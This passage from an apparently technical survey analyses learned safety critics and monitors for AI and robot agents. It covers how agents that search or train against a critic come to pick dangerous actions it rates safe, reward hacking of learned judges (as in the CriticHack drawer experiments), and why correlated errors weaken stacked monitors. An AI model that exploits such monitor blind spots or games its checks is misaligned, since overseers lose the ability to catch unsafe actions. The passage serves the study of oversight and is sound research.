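Even so, a bootstrapped reachability critic trained on this signal was useful. Its estimates determined which training steps taught the policy to complete the task and which taught it to return to safety. On five simulated tasks, the resulting policies had 21% to 74% lower safety costs than those of SafeVLA, an earlier method that uses a penalty weight, and succeeded more often on all five. With the wheeled robot, the success rate rose from 34% to 54%.

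The quality of the signal made little difference to these results. Swapping the larger judge for the smaller one changed the wheeled robot's success from 54% to 56% and its cost from 6.9 to 7.6. On the one task where the critic could use the true distance to obstacles, doing so raised success from 32% to 38% and lowered cost from 1.3 to 1.13. A policy can apparently benefit from a rough signal, so its success is poor evidence that the critic would work as a monitor. ShieldVLA doesn't run a critic after training, and Tayal and Nambi don't claim that their critic could work as a monitor.

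Tayal and Nambi also tried a plain collision signal, worth −1 in safe states and +5 in a collision. It gave lower costs than the judge's scores did on two of four tasks but sharply reduced success on both, probably because the signal has no intermediate values to show that a collision is approaching.

The paper's formula also sets the target at the end of an episode to only (1 − γ) times the final danger signal. If the code follows the formula and γ = 0.99, a collision that ends the episode would count as 0.05 instead of 5, and the critic would rate a state as safe if it were 5 or more steps from an inevitable collision, instead of 179 or more.

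Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested eleven vision-language models as danger signals for a robot arm. Each model saw two camera views and a written rule, such as a list of objects that the arm must not disturb, and had to decide whether the arm had broken the rule. The test used 250 cases with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of the violations. Five models caught fewer than 10%, and two of those caught none. One of those two was Qwen3-VL-8B, which ShieldVLA uses as its judge, although ShieldVLA asks it for graded scores instead of a yes or no.

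A critic trained on such labels would learn to treat most violations as safe, and better bootstrapping would not correct this. Tabbara and colleagues therefore trained their own filter on true distances from the simulator. A single bootstrapped critic read the written rule along with the images, so a user could change the rule without retraining.

The critic did respond to the rule, since in scenes with two objects the arm hit the forbidden one in 26% of runs and touched the permitted one in 74%. But with a correct danger signal, the filter only reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of runs on a grasping task and from 84% to 72% on a wiping task, where the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%.

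Replacing the camera images with exact object positions left the collision rate at 46% on the grasping task and lowered it to 48% on the wiping task. Neither the danger signal nor the vision system can explain the remaining collisions, so they must have come from the critic, its fallback or the way the filter combined the two.

ReGuard's danger signal is trustworthy because a simulator can measure distances and add up prices. Pandya and colleagues list the need for such a simulator as a limitation. An agent that edits code or sends emails can cause harm that shows up weeks later or that nobody records. None of these studies tested a bootstrapped monitor on that kind of work.

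## What happens when a capable agent optimises against the critic

Every false-safe rate in the tests above is an average over situations and actions that someone chose for the test. An agent in use chooses its own actions, and it may pick the ones that the critic gets wrong much more often than a test would. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The critic rates some dangerous actions as safe.
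2. Some of those actions earn the agent more reward than the safe alternatives.
3. The agent searches widely enough to find them.
4. Nothing corrects the critic's estimates for them in time.

If all four hold, the agent will fail more often than its critic's tested false-safe rate suggests. The agent only has to prefer higher reward; it doesn't have to intend harm or know that the critic exists.

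The first premise holds for almost every learned critic in the earlier sections, including ReGuard. The second is plausible because speed and shortcuts are often both rewarding and dangerous. Gao and colleagues describe high-cost states that look "deceptively safe" and attract the agent because it expects high reward there. Whether the third and fourth premises hold depends on the agent and how people use it.

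### One thousand candidates

Suppose 0.2% of the candidate actions that pass the critic are dangerous. If an agent considers 1,000 independent candidates that pass, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 86%.

Whether the agent picks a dangerous candidate depends on the rewards. Suppose it always picks the candidate with the highest reward. If dangerous and safe actions have the same distribution of rewards, every candidate is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the chosen action is dangerous 0.2% of the time, however many candidates there are.

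Now suppose rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and dangerous actions earn 2 more on average. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for choosing the top-scoring option that also works here. With N candidates, of which a share q are dangerous, the chance of choosing a dangerous one is

N × q × E[H(Y)ᴺ⁻¹]

where Y is the reward of a dangerous action and H(Y) is the chance that a random candidate earns less than Y.

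| Candidates | At least one is dangerous | Chosen action is dangerous, reward unrelated to danger | Chosen action is dangerous, dangerous actions earn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 18% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0.2% | 21% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.2% | 49% |

With 1,000 candidates, the agent in the last column chooses a dangerous action about 100 times as often as you would expect from the test rate. If dangerous actions earned 2 less on average, it would almost never choose one, and searching would make it safer. An agent's candidates also tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

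### An agent trained against the critic

Training steers a policy towards actions whose costs the critic underestimates (see the section on selection bias). Wu and colleagues measured critics that were still learning, but the effect is easier to measure with a fixed critic.

Leo Gao (not the Gao of MICE), John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this with language models in 2022. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models on its preferences, then optimised against those. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result in terms of KL divergence, which measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from where it started. The score from the fixed model at first rose with the square root of the divergence, then fell.

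Aouad and colleagues worked out how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Experiments over that range fitted the formula closely, although a plain logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well.

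In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that optimisation can go wrong while the usual checks look fine. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that judges from camera images how well a robot has done its task. Robometer isn't a safety critic, but it can make a similar error by giving a failure a good score.

| | Before training | After training on Robometer | After training on the simulator's record of success |
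|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the right drawer | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Failed and opened the wrong drawer | 14% | 25% | 16% |

The success rate improved. Robometer also had a high AUROC, 0.85, for ranking successes above failures, but most of the failures were feeble attempts that were easy to recognise. Its AUROC for ranking successes above wrong-drawer failures was 0.54, hardly better than chance. When Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% with Robometer's scores and to 10% with the simulator's record.

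They explain the increase with a standard result. If training maximises the score r minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy scales the frequency of each kind of run in proportion to exp(r/β). Wrong-drawer runs scored 0.61 on average, successes 0.64, and all runs together 0.32. As a rough check, if every run gets the average score of its kind and β is 0.5, the formula gives a success rate of 30% and a wrong-drawer rate of 23%, close to the measured 27% and 25%.

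So a failure becomes more common if it outscores the runs it could replace, even if successes score higher. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three layouts would go wrong. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

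The same calculation applies to an agent trained on reward minus λ times estimated danger. An action that the critic wrongly rates as safe receives almost no penalty, so the agent will learn to take it more often if it earns more reward than the actions it replaces.

### An agent that only searches

An agent can also optimise against a fixed check without any training, by generating options until one passes. For example, a language model can keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that more attempts can't make a passing program more likely to be correct. In their experiments, when wrong programs were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to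 be wrong. Searching longer can therefore raise the error rate even if the agent doesn't prefer wrong programs.

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder to catch. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs passing the tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. (All of these models are now old.) Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models' passing programs were less often wrong. Both can be true, as a calculation with made-up success rates shows:

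| | Programs that are correct | Wrong programs that pass | Passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 2% | 7% |
| Strong model, same task | 90% | 31% | 3% |
| Strong model, harder task | 50% | 31% | 24% |

A critic tested on a weak agent's mistakes may therefore perform much worse with a stronger agent, particularly if people give the stronger agent harder work.

Other systems keep the option with the highest score instead of the first one that passes. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for a broad class of such methods, true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as the search grows. A longer search with an imperfect score therefore isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a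 score that is too high by the same amount for every option, which still ranks them correctly.

As the first section explained, a correct ranking isn't enough for a safety filter. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.3 too low everywhere, the limit is 1.5, and riskier actions earn more reward. An agent that searches well will choose actions with a true cost of about 1.8. The error might hardly show up in a test on randomly chosen actions, because few of them would have a true cost between 1.5 and 1.8.

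### An agent that only visits new states

A new task or route can take an agent to states that the critic wasn't trained on. Failures can then exceed the rate measured in testing even if the agent doesn't search and the dangerous actions earn no extra reward, so the second and third premises aren't needed.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a safety filter can misclassify unfamiliar dangers as safe. The filters use a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show next. The researchers trained one on a simulated car, without examples of the car entering a forbidden area. For a path into that area, the network wrongly predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A critic that learns from such predictions will rate the path as safe.

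One remedy is to train several networks to predict the next state and to treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. The fallback then steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. This was tested on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Runs that failed | Runs that timed out | Steps on which the filter intervened |
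|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The new filter cut failures by a third compared with the plain one but intervened about five times as often. Two methods that trained the critic to be pessimistic without measuring unfamiliarity had failure rates of 33% and 41%. Seo and colleagues also warn that the world model can be wrong about familiar situations, and their filter wouldn't detect those errors.

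The agent's surroundings can also change. Huriot and colleagues trained a critic on a simulated car with precise steering, then added random steering errors. With a fixed threshold, the car spent about 5 steps per run in states the critic rated unsafe, up from about 1 before the change. A threshold calibrated before the change would have lost its guarantee.

### Retraining the critic

The fourth premise is false if the critic learns from the agent's own data quickly enough. After each failure, people could label the run and retrain the critic to give a higher estimate for the action responsible.

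Correcting the critic by retraining takes longer when failures are rare. Suppose an action that the critic wrongly rates as safe leads to failure 1% of the time. It will take 100 uses on average to record the first failure, and 299 uses to have a 95% chance of recording at least one. Retraining works only if people can tolerate the failures, notice them and trace them to the right action. The agent must also change slowly enough for the new critic to be ready before the agent finds the next error.

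According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the 2022 study found that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another approach, in which the reward model adapts to the policy's internal activity as that activity changes during training. Internal activity can reveal that an agent is behaving in a new way, but someone still has to determine whether the behaviour is harmful.

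Luo and colleagues suggest checking the critic before training starts. People run the starting policy, label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the critic's average score for each label. If wrong-object failures outscore the runs they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven it was made before training. The check took 120 to 512 labelled runs, while a full training run used 5,040. However, it only covers kinds of failure that people thought to label and that the starting policy sometimes produces.

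They also repaired the score. After each run, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its starting place, rendered the images again and rescored them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing, and wrong-drawer failures stayed at about the level reached with the simulator's record. This repair requires a simulator and an error whose cause people already understand.

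### Limiting the search

Considering fewer candidates gives the agent fewer chances to find the critic's errors. In the table of candidates, keeping dangerous choices below 1% would limit the agent to six candidates, which may be too few for difficult work.

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the point beyond which more search does harm. It needs examples with both the critic's score and the true outcome, so it can't choose a safe limit for a kind of harm nobody has measured. The right limit also depends on the critic. When an agent keeps the best of N options, the KL divergence is roughly log N − 1. The formula from Aouad and colleagues then implies that the number of options worth considering grows at most in proportion to the size of the critic's training set.

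Limiting how far training moves the policy may only delay the problem. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures kept increasing as the policy moved further from where it started, so stopping early would have prevented some of them but also reduced the improvement in success.

A limit has to count candidates everywhere the agent searches. If an agent weighs a thousand plans in its own reasoning and submits one, a filter that counts submissions will record one candidate. The agent has still picked the best of a thousand, and if it predicts reward well, its choice will be about as risky as in the table.

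### Keeping the critic's verdicts from the agent

People could also freeze the critic and keep its scores and verdicts out of the agent's training. The agent then couldn't learn which dangerous actions the critic approves, so it wouldn't be training against it.

This is difficult with a safety filter, because blocking an action changes what happens next, and the agent can learn from that. The racing car in the first section trained with its safety controller switched on, and learned to drive faster without triggering it. To avoid this, people would have to train the agent without the filter, or use the critic only for warnings that never affect the agent's reward.

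Even then, the critic's errors must be unrelated to reward. The agent in the table of candidates is never shown a score, and the critic removes only the dangerous actions it detects. The agent still chooses a dangerous action 21% of the time because the dangerous actions that remain earn more reward.

A frozen critic also learns nothing about new states. It would need a fresh test whenever the agent, its tasks or its surroundings changed.

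### Adding a second monitor

A second monitor can catch what the first one misses, provided that the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 5% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, the second will catch 95% of the dangerous actions that get past the first. If their errors have a correlation of φ, the chance that the second also misses an action the first has missed is

0.05 + φ(1 − 0.05)

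With φ = 0.39, this is 42%, so the second monitor catches only 58%. The table applies this to 1,000 candidates in the case where dangerous actions earn more reward.

| | Dangerous share of passing actions | At least one in 1,000 is dangerous | Chosen action is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.2% | 86% | 21% |
| Two, independent errors | 0.01% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 0.08% | 57% | 9.5% |

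The 0.39 figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of language models that grade text. With that average correlation between their errors, nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. These were ordinary grading errors, so the errors of monitors watching for rare dangers could be more strongly or more weakly correlated.

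Choosing monitors from different companies may help less than people expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and that judges are especially lenient towards models from their own provider. But Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated even across two kinds of judge. Some of that agreement may come from unclear grading rules or disputed labels instead of a weakness the judges share.

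Taking a majority vote among judges can increase the share of wrong answers accepted. Iyengar compared a single verdict from a pool of eight judges with a majority of nine verdicts from the same pool. On a mathematics benchmark, the majority accepted 53% of wrong answers, compared with 51% for a single verdict, because many wrong answers fooled most of the judges. On difficult science questions, however, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single verdict did. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it.

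People can measure how independent two monitors are by giving both the same known hazards and counting the ones that both miss. If each monitor misses 5% of 1,000 hazards, independent monitors would both miss two or three of them, while monitors whose misses have a correlation of 0.39 would both miss about 21. The hazards should include actions that the agent's own search produces, because in use the monitors will be checking the actions that the agent rates highest.
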